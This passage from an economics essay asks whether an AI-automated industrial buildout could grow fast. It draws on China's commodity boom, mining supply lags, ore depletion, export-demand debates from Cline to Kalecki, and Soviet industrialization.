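The latest steel figure comes from Jardim's *Global steel production declined by 2% in 2025* (2026), the latest aluminium figure from the US Geological Survey, and the latest copper and coal figures from the World Bank's *Commodity Markets* (2022). The other copper, aluminium and coal figures are rounded industry statistics. The World Bank puts China's share of iron ore use even higher, at 73% in 2013, but it counts ore by weight, and Chinese ore contains much less iron than most.

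Other countries have had shares this large before. Britain used 60% of the world's copper in the late 1870s and the United States used 58% in 1945, but both took many decades to reach those shares. China's share rose from less than 10% in the 1990s to 58% in 2020.

### The price boom

The table gives monthly average prices in US dollars, rounded and not adjusted for inflation. The starting price is the average for 2000.

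| Material | 2000 | Peak | Low in 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron ore, per tonne | 29 | 187 (February 2011) | 40 |
| Copper, per tonne | 1,800 | 9,900 (February 2011) | 4,500 |
| Australian coal, per tonne | 26 | 180 (July 2008) | 50 |
| Crude oil, per barrel | 28 | 133 (July 2008) | 30 |
| Aluminium, per tonne | 1,550 | 3,070 (July 2008) | 1,470 |

The price rise was smaller when averaged across commodities and adjusted for inflation. *The Role of Income and Substitution in Commodity Demand* finds that real metal prices nearly doubled between 2000 and 2011, while energy prices rose by almost 150%. Most prices later fell, but in 2020 they were still well above their 1985–2000 average.

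The IMF (2008) calculated that China accounted for about 90% of the growth in world copper use in 2000–06, and the World Bank gives the same share for metals as a whole in 1995–2020. China mattered less for oil. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that developing countries accounted for all the growth in oil use over the previous decade, but China's share of consumption was only about 10% in 2010.

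However, prices also depend on how fast supply can grow, so a country's share of extra consumption is not its share of the price rise. Chinese use of aluminium grew about as fast as its use of copper, yet the price of aluminium stayed fairly flat apart from a brief peak in 2008. The World Bank attributes this stability mostly to new Chinese smelters. Bauxite, the ore of aluminium, is plentiful, and China could build smelters quickly. Copper became expensive because mines could not expand as fast as smelters did.

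Some of China's demand had also moved there from other countries. Rich countries' share of world metal use fell from nearly three quarters in 1995 to under a quarter in 2020, partly because factories relocated. Columbia Business School's *China Effect and Future Commodity Prices* notes that China re-exported a lot of metal inside manufactured goods. It also reports that between 2001 and 2006 copper prices fell by 30% in some years and rose by 150% in others, while Chinese demand for copper grew by a fairly steady 20% a year. Stockpiling and speculation probably explain some of those swings. But steady demand growth can also make prices jump, because prices change little until spare mine capacity and warehouse stocks run out.

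The World Bank estimated that one percentage point less growth in China would lower average commodity prices by about 6% after two years, as Mining.com reports in *CHARTS*. At that rate, Chinese growth of 6% instead of 10% would have made commodities about a fifth cheaper after two years, which would have undone only part of the boom.

### Why new supply came late

World steel output grew by only about 1% a year between 1970 and 2000, so mining companies had little reason to add capacity before the boom. Real copper prices reached their low for the century in 2001. Then steelmakers and cable makers needed more ore and copper than mines could produce. They ran down stocks and bid against each other until some buyers did without. Mining companies got more out of existing mines and reopened expensive ones, but this added little supply.

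High prices made new mines worth building, but expanding an existing mine usually takes a few years, and opening a new one takes much longer. Vespignani and Smyth (2024) cite an International Energy Agency estimate that some critical minerals can take as much as 12.5 years to go from exploration to first production. New copper mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Peru and Zambia opened only after 2010, several years into the boom.

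By then demand was growing more slowly. China's metal use grew by 10.3% a year in 1995–2008 but by 3.2% a year in 2010–14. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Chinese Steel Market and Demand for Bulk Commodities* (2017) describes a considerable increase in iron ore supply after heavy investment in mines. The price of ore fell by more than three quarters between 2011 and the end of 2015.

Economists describe the delay with supply elasticities. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%, and it is much lower in the short run than after new mines have had time to open. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. If buyers want more at every price, then

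new price ÷ old price = (new demand ÷ old demand)^(1/(s + d))

where s is the elasticity of supply, d is the elasticity of demand, and demand means what buyers would take at the old price. Suppose that demand rises by 30% and d is 0.2. The supply elasticities below are illustrative.

| | Supply elasticity | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | 100 | 100 |
| In the first year or two | 0.1 | 240 | 109 |
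| After new mines open | 1.0 | 124 | 124 |

At first the price more than doubles while output rises by only 9%. Once the new mines open, the price falls by almost half but stays above its old level because the new deposits cost more to mine.

Japan's boom suggests that fast growth does not have to set off such a cycle. World steel output grew by nearly 6% a year in 1950–70, slightly faster than in 2000–10, yet the real price of iron ore fell during the 1960s. Australia had large, rich deposits available, and Japanese steelmakers signed long contracts that let mining companies build in advance. Much of the later price rise may therefore have occurred because mining companies did not expect the surge in demand, after thirty years in which the world needed few new mines.

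### What the boom cost China

China kept growing by about 10% a year while its materials became several times more expensive. This was mainly because the imports were a small part of a large economy, so it is not strong evidence that scarce materials do little harm.

In 2011 China paid roughly $380 billion for imported iron ore, crude oil and copper, or about 5% of its GDP. At 2000 prices, adjusted for American inflation, the same quantities would have cost about $115 billion. The $265 billion difference was 3.5% of GDP, and oil accounted for nearly half of it. Spread over eleven years, this loss lowered income growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This rough calculation uses rounded trade figures, leaves out smaller imports, and ignores the possibility that Chinese exporters passed some of the cost on to foreign customers.

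The loss of income would have been larger without Chinese coal. Coal met nearly 85% of the growth in China's energy use between 1995 and 2020, and China mined almost all of that coal itself. When coal became more expensive, Chinese power stations and steelworks paid more, but most of the money went to Chinese mines. China burned about 3.5 billion tonnes in 2011, and importing it all at that year's prices would have roughly doubled the loss.

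Domestic iron ore helped less. Holloway and colleagues put its average iron content at 33%, compared with 62% in Australia, and most of it lies far from the coastal steelworks. Measured by iron content, imports rose from about 10% of China's supply in the late 1980s to over 50% by 2010. High prices still encouraged Chinese mines to dig ore that would otherwise have been too low-grade to be worth mining, and their output roughly kept pace with steel production in the five years to 2010.

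That cushion has since shrunk. Chinese mines produced 984 million tonnes of ore in 2025, with an iron content of only 20–30% (Russell, 2026, *China's weak steel output, strong iron ore imports show structural shift*). China imported a record 1.26 billion tonnes that year, according to customs data in Mining.com's *Column* (2026). If those imports averaged 62% iron, they contained about three quarters of the iron in China's total supply, or slightly more.

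A country that uses more of its own materials also leaves less for everyone else. China mined 73,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2000 and used about 19,000, according to Menzie (2012). In 2010 it mined over 120,000 tonnes but used 87,000, so the surplus fell from about 54,000 tonnes to little more than 33,000. Rare earths go into the strong magnets in electric motors, and foreign manufacturers had come to rely on that surplus.

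The world as a whole owns all its mines, so it is in the position China was in with coal. On iron ore, Australia and Brazil gained much of what China lost, but a worldwide buildout would have no foreign mine owners to pay. High prices would still move income from the builders to the mine owners, who might spend it on something other than the buildout. The loss to the world as a whole would be the extra machines, energy and work that each tonne takes, and the factories that nobody can build while the mines catch up with demand.

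### How fast mines could open

A buildout could run short of copper while there was still plenty in the ground. The world has mined about 800 million tonnes of copper, and nearly all of it is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would take about that much again. Reserves, the deposits that companies could mine profitably today, contain 980 million tonnes. But mines produce only about 23 million tonnes a year, so producing another 800 million would take about 35 years at the present rate. To do it in five years, mines would need to produce seven times as much each year.

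A buildout that doubled machine shops and power plants but not houses would need less copper than one that doubled everything. It would still have to start its mines long before it needed the ore. Suppose a mine takes five years from the decision to build it to its first ore. If demand grows by 5% a year, companies must plan today for 1.3 times present output. If it grows by 20% a year, as in China's steel boom, they must plan for 2.5 times present output, and if it doubles every year, for 32 times.

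In the price example, if demand doubled before any new mine could open, the price would rise tenfold and output would rise by only 26%. The formula is unreliable for such a large change, but it shows why faster growth would cause much worse shortages than China's growth did. Few companies would build 32 times as many mines based only on a forecast. A central plan or long-term contracts like Japan's could make them more willing, but a wrong forecast would then waste far more equipment.

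AI might also shorten the 12.5-year wait. Vespignani and Smyth suggest that it could raise mineral production at every stage of mining. Part of the wait is spent on exploration and permits, when little capital has been invested, and software could plausibly speed up the search for deposits. Faster planning would help less with digging shafts or laying railways, which would depend on how many machines were available.

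### Poorer ore and growth

Companies usually mine the richest and most accessible deposits first, so over time they must dig more rock for each tonne of metal. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. Halving the copper content doubles the rock a mine must dig and crush for each tonne of metal, and roughly doubles the equipment it needs.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how far this would slow a fully automated economy. Its calculation, explained in a later section, gives a doubling time of 10.6 months before depletion, with plants running around the clock except for maintenance. The paper then multiplies the capital that mines and wells need for each unit of output. The table converts the resulting growth rates into months per doubling.

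| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 11.1 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 10.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Oil and gas | 11.4 | 14.3 | 20.3 | 35.7 |
| All mining and drilling | 12.0 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 50.1 |

Copper mining could need twenty times as much capital and barely affect growth, because it is a small part of the economy. Binder puts all mining at about 1% of output. Oil and gas matter far more because they use much more capital.

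How much the capital requirement would rise depends on the size of the economy. These estimates are for an economy two, five and ten times the present size, using today's techniques.

| Material | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium, a rare earth | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
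| Natural gas | 1.3 | about 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | about 2 | not possible | not possible |

On these figures, poorer metal ores would add only about a week to each of the first few doublings, because a machine-building economy uses mostly steel, and iron is abundant.

Oil is different because people burn most of it. About 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable, nearly as much as the world has used so far. Building a second economy the size of today's would take 700–1,000 billion barrels, and one five times the present size would take 2,500–3,500 billion. Coal would last much longer, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* predicts that burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

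An economy that gave up fossil fuels would need more equipment for each unit of power. At the costs expected for 2030, its doubling time would be about 17 months on nuclear power and 18 or 19 months on solar power with four hours of battery storage. At 2023 costs, the doubling time on solar would be 22 months. These estimates are probably too favourable to solar, since four hours of storage will not keep a factory running through the night. The economy would have to build more batteries, keep other power stations or leave machines idle at night.

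### Objections about scarce resources

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Binder's own figures support this for oil, which would run out long before GDP grew that much. They also raise doubts about copper. At ten times the present economy, mines would be working ore with about 0.15% copper. Below 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

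Growing 30-fold would take about five doublings, so this objection still allows several years of very fast growth. It also assumes that the economy keeps using the same materials. Aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the earth's crust, can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity, so the switch would add to the demand for power stations. Factories can also make liquid fuel from coal or gas, though this costs more than pumping oil.

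Metals that industry uses in tiny amounts count for little in the growth calculation, even if robots would be hard to build without them. Dysprosium, for example, makes up 2–4% of the magnets in motors that run hot. Ferrite magnets contain no dysprosium but store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, a serious drawback for a robot that has to carry its own motors.

Mines could get more dysprosium by digging up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths and discarding the surplus. That would be wasteful but possible, at least until the good deposits ran out. Costs would then rise quickly, as the example of gold, which electronics makers use for contacts and fine wires, shows. Ordinary rock contains about 4 grams of gold per thousand tonnes, so getting today's output of more than 3,000 tonnes a year from it would mean processing about 800 billion tonnes of rock, some eight times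 as much material as the world now extracts for all purposes. Long before that, manufacturers would have to recycle more of their gold or use less of it.

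## Finding the buyers when everyone expands at once

Factories with enough machines, money and materials still need buyers for what they make. South Korea and Taiwan sold much of their manufacturing output to foreigners, which a worldwide buildout could not do. How much this matters depends on whether many countries can all find foreign buyers at once and whether a closed economy needs foreign buyers at all. These questions are separate because exporters could crowd one another out of foreign markets even if there were enough demand worldwide to buy everything produced.

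### Whether every country could export like South Korea

By the early 1980s many economists were advising developing countries to copy East Asia's exporters. Cline (1982), in *Can the East Asian model of development be generalized?*, suspected that this advice rested on a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what works for one exporter works when all do it at once. He calculated what would happen if every developing country exported as large a share of its output as Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan did, after allowing for differences in size and income.

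*The Fallacy of Composition* (Mayer 2003) reviews Cline's calculation and the debate that followed. To follow East Asia, some Latin American countries would have had to export about twenty times as much, and other developing countries nearly ten times as much. Developing countries together would have supplied 61% of developed countries' imports in 1976 instead of 17%. If the developed countries had kept buying as much from one another, their purchases from developing countries would have risen more than sevenfold. Cline expected governments to protect an industry once imports took more than about 15% of its home market, so he concluded that most countries could not follow East Asia.

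Ranis (1985), in a comment on Cline's article, replied that as a country gains capital and skills, it moves from exporting shirts to exporting ships or electronics and leaves the shirt market to poorer countries. Oleh Havrylyshyn added in 1990 that exporters spend their earnings. During the 1970s, rich countries' sales to developing countries grew about as fast as their purchases from them, and developing countries could also buy more from each other.

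Robert Rowthorn tried to allow for these objections in 1997. He estimated how much 53 other countries would export if they matched the four successful exporters, after adjusting for income. Their manufactured exports to rich countries would have been three times their actual level in 1990. If their income per person also doubled while the rich economies grew by 40%, their share of the manufactures used in rich countries would rise from 2.1% to 11.9%. That average is below Cline's threshold, though the share for clothing would probably be well above it. Rowthorn thought rich countries would accept the change only while their own economies were growing strongly.

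Price evidence suggests that the problem is worst for countries selling simple goods. Alfred Maizels and colleagues compared the prices of manufactures that the European Union bought from developing countries with those it sold to them between 1979 and 1994. The relative price of the developing countries' exports fell by less than 1% a year for East and South-East Asia but by about 5% a year for the least developed countries. At 5% a year, a unit of exports buys less than half as much after 15 years. UNCTAD's *Competition and the Fallacy of Composition* also finds weakening prices for developing countries' less skill-intensive exports, though no clear, steep fall for developing countries as a whole.

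Small exporters could avoid falling prices even in clothing. Textiles and clothing rose from under 10% to almost 50% of Sri Lanka's exports between 1978 and 1998, and their relative price went up. But Sri Lanka supplied only about 1% of the world market, so its success is weak evidence of what would have happened if India and China had done the same.

Some economic models predict a better outcome. Will Martin found in 1993 that when investment or better techniques drive the expansion, developing countries' exports reinforce one another, because each country buys more from the others as its income rises. Mayer objects that the model assumes buyers switch between suppliers equally readily no matter how much they already buy. This amounts to assuming that a modest price cut will always sell a lot more clothing, which is the point in dispute.

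### China's surplus

China is now the largest test of Cline's argument. Its customs service recorded a goods surplus of about $1.19 trillion in 2025, up from about $990 billion in 2024. The 2025 surplus was roughly 6% of China's GDP and 1.2% of the rest of the world's.

The United States raised its additional tariffs on Chinese goods as high as 145% in April 2025, then cut them to 30% in May. Chinese exports to the United States fell by about a fifth that year, but sales elsewhere grew enough that total exports rose by more than 5%. Some of the countries receiving those goods put up barriers too. In January 2026 Mexico raised tariffs to as much as 50% on many products from China and other countries it has no trade agreement with.

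Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned in Beijing in December 2025 that China was too large to get much more growth from exports, and that relying on them would worsen trade tensions. In its annual review of China, published in February 2026, the IMF again urged the government to shift towards domestic consumption.

Georgieva's warning follows from simple arithmetic. If an economy sells more than it buys, the rest of the world must run a deficit of the same size:

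deficit as a share of the rest's output = surplus as a share of the exporter's output × s/(1 − s)

where s is the exporter's share of world output. The table assumes a surplus of 6%.

| Exporter's share of world output | Deficit in the rest of the world, share of its output |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 17% (about China's share at market exchange rates) | 1.2% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 54% |

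A small exporter could run such a surplus for decades without anyone noticing, but an economy that made up three quarters of the world could not. But the formula limits only surpluses, not exports that pay for imports. Countries that spend all their earnings on each other's goods create as much demand as they use up.

### Splitting growth into home demand and exports

To find out how much of a boom foreign buyers supported, economists start from the accounting rule

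GDP = household spending + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

and divide the increase in each item by the previous year's GDP. The treatment of imports can change the result completely.

Suppose GDP is 100. Domestic buyers spend 105, exports are 10 and imports are 15. A year later domestic buyers spend 113, exports are 16 and imports are 20, so GDP is 109. Exports rose by 6, which looks like two thirds of the growth of 9. But exports minus imports rose by only 1, from −5 to −4, which looks like a ninth of it.

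The 6 is too high because it includes foreign cotton and parts that exporters merely passed on, and the 1 is too low because it subtracts machines and food imported by domestic buyers. If exporters used 3 of the imports in the first year and 5 in the second, the domestically produced part of their sales rose from 7 to 11, so exports account for 4 of the 9 points.

Siwook Lee (2019) made this correction for South Korea in *How Large is the impact of Exports on Economic Growth?*, using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

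| Period | Exports minus all imports, share of growth | Exports minus their own imported content, share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–70 | −16% | 22% |
| 1971–80 | −20% | 19% |
| 1981–90 | 2% | 22% |
| 1991–2000 | 4% | 32% |
| 2001–14 | 25% | 51% |

The correction makes a large difference because the exporters' share of South Korea's imports rose from under 4% in 1960 to 29% in 1980. On the corrected figures, foreign buyers directly supported about a fifth of growth during the boom, or roughly two percentage points a year. They mattered more to manufacturing than to the economy as a whole. Lee cites estimates from an earlier study that exports accounted for 40% of the growth in manufacturing output in 1963–75 and 48% in 1975–90, when exports overtook home demand as a source of that growth.

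Japan relied less on foreign buyers. Its exports stayed at about a tenth of GDP through most of its boom, so they could have directly accounted for only about a tenth of the growth in spending, and less after subtracting the imported cotton and ore used to make them. Boltho (1996), in *Was Japanese Growth Export-Led?*, applied five tests and found that domestic forces drove Japan's long-run growth, above all in 1952–73, though he allows that exports may have been crucial in starting several upswings. The economic historian Carl Mosk also describes Japan's growth as led by investment rather than exports.

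China has recently relied more heavily on foreign buyers. Its statistics bureau attributes about a third of growth in 2025 to exports minus all imports. The same measure gave negative figures for South Korea's boom.

These shares don't measure what a country would have lost without foreign buyers, since exports also paid for machines, and the exporters' workers could have made other things. Even so, home buyers took most of the additional output in both countries, so a boom can rely mainly on home demand.

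### Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky

In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the Marxist writer Rosa Luxemburg claimed that a capitalist economy could not grow by selling only to itself. Workers can spend only their wages. Owners buy some goods for themselves but must save part of their profits to expand their businesses, which leaves some output without a buyer. She concluded that this output had to be sold to people outside the capitalist system, such as peasants and the inhabitants of colonies. English mills sold cotton cloth to peasants in Europe, India and Africa, and English ironworks supplied materials for railways in America and Australia.

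The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had already given the opposite answer in the 1890s. He argued that owners can spend their savings on machines and use those machines to make more machines. In the passages Luxemburg quotes, he holds that output always finds buyers if industries expand in the right proportions, because each new product is also new purchasing power. In his view, total demand could grow even while people consumed less. According to Bukharin's *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* (1925), Tugan-Baranovsky argued that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for consumer goods falls, but other demand grows to make up for it.

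Luxemburg found it absurd to expand coal mines in order to expand ironworks, and ironworks in order to expand machine shops, because she could not see who would benefit. In her view, owners who did this would be making machines "to no purpose whatever".

### A sales-balance table

The arithmetic supports Tugan-Baranovsky. The next table uses the method from Kalecki's *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics* (1968). It describes an economy with no trade or government, in which workers spend all their wages. Each industry's output includes the raw materials that went into it.

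| | Output | Wages | Profit | Bought by workers | Bought by owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 30 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 30 |
| Consumer goods | 70 | 42 | 28 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Everything produced is sold. The makers of consumer goods pay their own workers 42 and get it back when those workers shop. They also sell 18 to workers from the machine industry and 10 to owners, and these sales make up their profit of 28. Owners spend their total profit of 40, with 10 going to consumer goods and 30 to machines.

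The economy can also grow. Suppose its capital is worth 200 and 5% of it wears out each year. Spending 30 on machines then raises capital by 10% (30/200 − 5%). If the workforce also grows by 10%, next year's output is 110, and all of it sells if owners spend 33 on machines and 11 on consumer goods.

The balance depends on the owners, because workers can spend only what employers pay them. In this economy

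total sales = owners' spending ÷ (1 − wages' share of output)

which gives 40/0.4 = 100. Suppose owners become cautious and buy only 20 of machines. Sales fall to 30/0.4 = 75. Owners are no richer for having spent less, because their profits fall from 40 to 30, exactly the amount they cut. A quarter of the factories now stand idle, which gives the owners a reason to invest even less. If they only replace worn-out machines, at a cost of 10, sales fall to 50.

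Kalecki saw no reason why such an economy would have to recover. He thought it might go on replacing old machines without growing.

Kalecki therefore agreed with neither side completely. He thought Luxemburg wrongly imagined owners deciding jointly how much to invest and despairing at the lack of a final market. Tugan-Baranovsky's case is also weaker because owners decide separately. They could sell everything they produce if they all invested enough, but they "certainly do not invest as a class", as Kalecki wrote in a 1967 article that *Short note on the supermultiplier* (2020) discusses. He thought that if an economy grows without outside buyers, technical progress must be giving individual firms reasons to invest, though it might not prompt enough investment to keep every factory busy.

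World economic history does not settle the dispute. The world economy has grown for two centuries without outside buyers, but for much of that time capitalist firms could sell to the peasants and colonies Luxemburg had in mind. Governments were also spending heavily during the fastest growth, in 1950–73, so the record does not prove that private investment alone would have created enough demand to buy everything produced.

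### Who would buy the output of AI-directed factories

Automation would move income from workers, who spend nearly all of it, to owners, who may spend less of it. The owners would include shareholders in AI, robot and chip companies, and people who own land or mines. Governments could tax some of this income. The next table shows the same economy with a smaller share of output going to wages.

| Wages' share of output | Sales if owners still spend 40 | Owners' spending needed to sell 100 |
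|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 40% | 67 | 60 |
| 20% | 50 | 80 |
| 0% | 40 | 100 |

If wages fall to 20% of output and owners spend no more than before, half the output goes unsold. But if owners still consume 10 of every 100 units of output and buy 70 units of machines instead of 30, everything sells and capital grows by 30% a year instead of 10%. The same automation could therefore cause a slump or a boom, depending on what owners do with their extra income. Owners could not switch immediately, because machine makers would need time to expand.

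Readers of Binder's series argued about this in terms close to Luxemburg's and Tugan-Baranovsky's. One pointed out that factories today make things because people eventually want them, and asked who would buy a car every other day. This reader thought the economy could grow only as fast as people's wants did, as long as people remained in control.

Another reader compared the buildout to someone landing on an alien planet and covering it with automated factories, which could keep doubling whether or not the local animals wanted the products. The first reader objected that this left out human control. The other replied that people might want factories for an arms race, or to remake the world to suit a religion or ideology, and that such projects have no natural limit. The first reader accepted that such growth was possible but considered it a special case rather than a normal extension of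 today's economy.

The sceptic is right that households could not absorb the output for long. They now buy a little over half of what the world produces. After five doublings, output would be 32 times as large. Even if household spending had risen fivefold by then, it would cover only about 9% of that output, and other buyers would have to take the remaining 91%.

Investors might buy the output, at least for a while. Binder argues that competition would push firms and countries to keep reinvesting. If two countries start out equal and one doubles its output every 10 months by reinvesting everything, while the other takes 20 months, the first will be more than twice as large after two years. A government that feared its neighbour would therefore have a reason to keep building, even without knowing what the extra factories were ultimately for. Private investment would be harder to sustain,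 because a factory that makes robots is profitable only while somebody is buying robots. Investors who expected the expansion to stop in three years would want to stop buying sooner, and if enough of them did, the expansion would end.

Common ownership could remove part of this difficulty. Tugan-Baranovsky wrote that if planners knew all demands and could move workers and capital freely, supply would never exceed demand, however little people consumed. A single company or state that owned the mines, steelworks and robot factories could come close to this. Its plan would send steel straight to the next factory, so the steelworks would not have to find customers. AI systems could help with the calculations, but the owner would still need a reason to want what was produced. If thousands of rival companies ran the buildout, each with its own AI systems, they would face the problem Kalecki described.

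#### Governments, armies and households

Governments can also buy what investors will not. In the economy where cautious owners spend only 30 and sales fall to 75, suppose the government takes 10 of the owners' profits in tax, or borrows it from them, and spends it on power stations. Total spending apart from workers' is then 40 again, and sales recover to 100. If the government taxes workers instead, they buy 10 less and sales stay at 75. Kalecki thought military spending did this job in the rich countries of his time. Luxemburg had already counted governments among her outside buyers, and Kalecki judged that their purchases had become even more important to growth since she wrote.

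The government's choice of purchases doesn't affect sales, but it greatly affects growth. If it spent 10 on power stations, they would add to the capital stock, which would again grow by 10% a year. Spending the same amount on weapons would keep the same factories busy, but capital would grow by only 5%.

Military demand would also have to grow enormously to replace household demand. The world now spends about 2.5% of its output on armed forces. The United States spent around two fifths of its GDP on them at the height of the Second World War, so a much larger share is possible, but countries have spent so much only in emergencies.

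It would be simpler to keep households as buyers. Suppose robots do all the work and wages fall to zero. If the government taxes owners 60 and pays the money to households, households buy 60 of consumer goods, while owners buy 10 of consumer goods and 30 of machines. These are the same sales as in the original table, and capital still grows by 10% a year. Households could get the same income as dividends if they owned enough shares. Households can therefore remain customers without wages, although more consumption leaves less output for new machines. The fastest possible growth would require households to buy as little as possible, which a government may find hard to defend to voters.

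### Exporting as a test of quality

Besides paying East Asian firms, foreign buyers held them to standards on price, quality and delivery. An American shop could refuse a South Korean shirt with crooked seams and order from Taiwan instead, regardless of what officials in Seoul thought of the factory. Lee lists what exporters learned by meeting these standards among the main ways exports can raise productivity.

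Governments used the same test to decide whom to help. Mayer notes that South Korea and Taiwan combined incentives for exporters with performance standards that officials could check. Export sales are harder to inflate than a manager's report of a factory's output, because the foreign customer has to pay for them.

Competition at home can partly replace the test of selling abroad. The business scholar Michael Porter credited much of Japan's success to rivalry among Japanese firms and to demanding Japanese customers. The world as a whole also has plenty of rival firms, so a worldwide buildout would lose this test only if its factories no longer had to compete. That could happen under the common ownership that would solve the sales problem, because a factory that received its gearboxes according to a plan could not switch to another supplier.

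Engineers could measure some qualities directly, such as the strength of a steel bar or the power a motor draws. AI systems could inspect every part instead of a sample, and could trace a broken robot back to the machine that cut its gears. Planners could also have several factories make the same part and close the worst. Durability would be harder to judge in a fast expansion, because most of the machines would be too new to have worn out. In the original example, suppose the factories still make 30 units' worth of machines a year, but hidden flaws double the rate of wear from 5% to 10%. Once the flawed machines have replaced the older ones, capital grows by 5% a year instead of 10%, even though production figures looked healthy when the machines were made.

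## Testing the comparison on the Soviet Union and Maoist China

The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao built heavy industry quickly while trading little with the rest of the world. Among large economies, they are the closest examples of how fast industry can grow with few foreign customers and, for part of the time, few foreign machines. But they are seriously flawed tests, because both governments' policies killed millions and also affected growth rates.

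### How closed the two economies were

Foreign buyers took hardly any of the extra output in the Soviet Union or Maoist China. Soviet exports fell from about 3.5% of national income in 1930 to 0.5% in 1937. China's imports were about 2.5% of GDP in 1970, while South Korea spent over 9% of GDP on imported machinery alone in 1968.

However, both countries began with a lot of outside help and then lost most of it, the Soviet Union after 1931 and China in 1960. The years just before and after those losses are the most informative part of the record.

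The Soviet Union and Maoist China each started with roughly 5% of world output and only a small machine industry, whereas the world as a whole already makes every kind of machine. But Soviet and Chinese engineers could study furnaces and tractors that foreigners had already designed, while a worldwide buildout would have no outside designs to copy.

### Soviet growth, 1928–40

Estimates of Soviet growth in 1928–40 vary widely. Official statistics put national income growth at about 14% a year. The Soviet economist Grigory Khanin later recalculated it at about 3%, and most Western estimates are between 5 and 6%. Andrei Markevich and Steven Nafziger, in a chapter of O'Rourke and Williamson's *The Spread of Modern Industry to the Periphery since 1871* (2017), report 5.8% a year for GDP, 3.7% for GDP per head and about 10% for industry. Davies and Harrison estimate that real income per head rose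 by roughly 60% over the twelve years, or about 4% a year.

Part of the disagreement is about which year's prices to use. Suppose a country produces 100 tonnes of grain and 5 machines, and a machine costs as much as 4 tonnes of grain. Nine years later it produces 110 tonnes and 40 machines, and a machine costs as much as 1 tonne. At the old prices, output has grown from the equivalent of 120 tonnes of grain to 270, or 9.4% a year. At the new prices, it has grown from 105 to 150, or 4.0% a year. The American economist Abram Bergson found a similar gap for the Soviet Union in 1928–37, with growth of almost 12% a year at 1928 prices but only about 5% at 1937 prices.

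Measures of physical output avoid this problem. Between 1928 and 1940, Soviet electricity generation rose from 5 billion to 48.3 billion kilowatt-hours, or 21% a year, and steel output rose from about 4.3 million to 18.3 million tonnes, or 13% a year.

Soviet growth came mainly from added inputs, as Krugman stressed in his comparison with East Asia. In the accounts that Markevich and Nafziger use, capital grew by 9.0% a year, labour by 3.3% and total factor productivity by 1.7%. Net investment, which excludes the replacement of worn-out capital, rose from 10% of national income in 1928 to 23% in 1937. Most of it went into heavy industry, a strategy set out earlier in a planning model by the Soviet economist Grigory Feldman.

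### Foreign machines and engineers

The first Five-Year Plan (1928–32) depended on machines from capitalist countries. Arkady Rozengol'ts, the Soviet minister for foreign trade, was best placed to document this. His *Russia's Economic Growth* (1934) is propaganda, but it gives detailed customs figures.

| Soviet imports, millions of gold roubles | 1929 | 1931 | 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and accessories | 207 | 490 | 131 |
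| Tractors and spare parts | 35 | 80 | 2.4 |
| Other farm machines | 28 | 26 | 2.5 |
| Pig iron | 34 | 125 | 47 |
| Cotton | 117 | 40 | 10 |

In a different series he gave, spending on imported equipment also fell steeply, from over 600 million roubles in 1931 to about 60 million in 1933.

The Soviet Union imported almost 2 billion gold roubles of equipment under the plan. This was about $1 billion at the official exchange rate, or a little over 1% of GDP a year. That share understates Soviet dependence on imports, because they included much of the country's most advanced machinery. Foreigners supplied 62% of the lathes installed during the plan. By this measure, the Soviet Union depended on foreign equipment nearly as much as South Korea did in the 1960s.

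Imported machines could also reduce the need for later imports. According to Rozengol'ts, the Soviet Union spent more than 225 million roubles on foreign tractors but only 75–80 million on equipment for its own tractor factories, after which it no longer needed to import tractors.

Foreign engineers came to the Soviet Union with the machines. The historian Stephen Kotkin told the Los Angeles Times that every project in the industrialization drive had significant Western technical help (*Russia's Emergency Call for Western Know-How Has Familiar Ring*). Ford helped design car plants, and the Cleveland firm Arthur McKee helped build the steelworks at Magnitogorsk. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) puts the technical assistance from American firms in 1928–34 at about $250 million, or 1.2% of Soviet GDP in 1928.

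They also measured the effect of one group of foreign workers. In 1931–33 more than 5,000 Americans and Canadians of Finnish origin moved to Soviet Karelia, next to Finland, many to work in the timber industry. They brought tractors, saws and axes, and trained local foremen in courses with about 200 hours of theory and 600 of practice. Output per worker in the wood-processing firms that received them rose by about 60% relative to firms that received none. The gain lasted at least until 1938, after many of the foreigners had gone home or fallen victim to Stalin's purges. It was larger where local people had more education or spoke a language close to Finnish. The result probably overstates what foreigners did for Soviet industry as a whole, because they made up about 4% of industrial workers in Karelia but at most 0.2% nationally.

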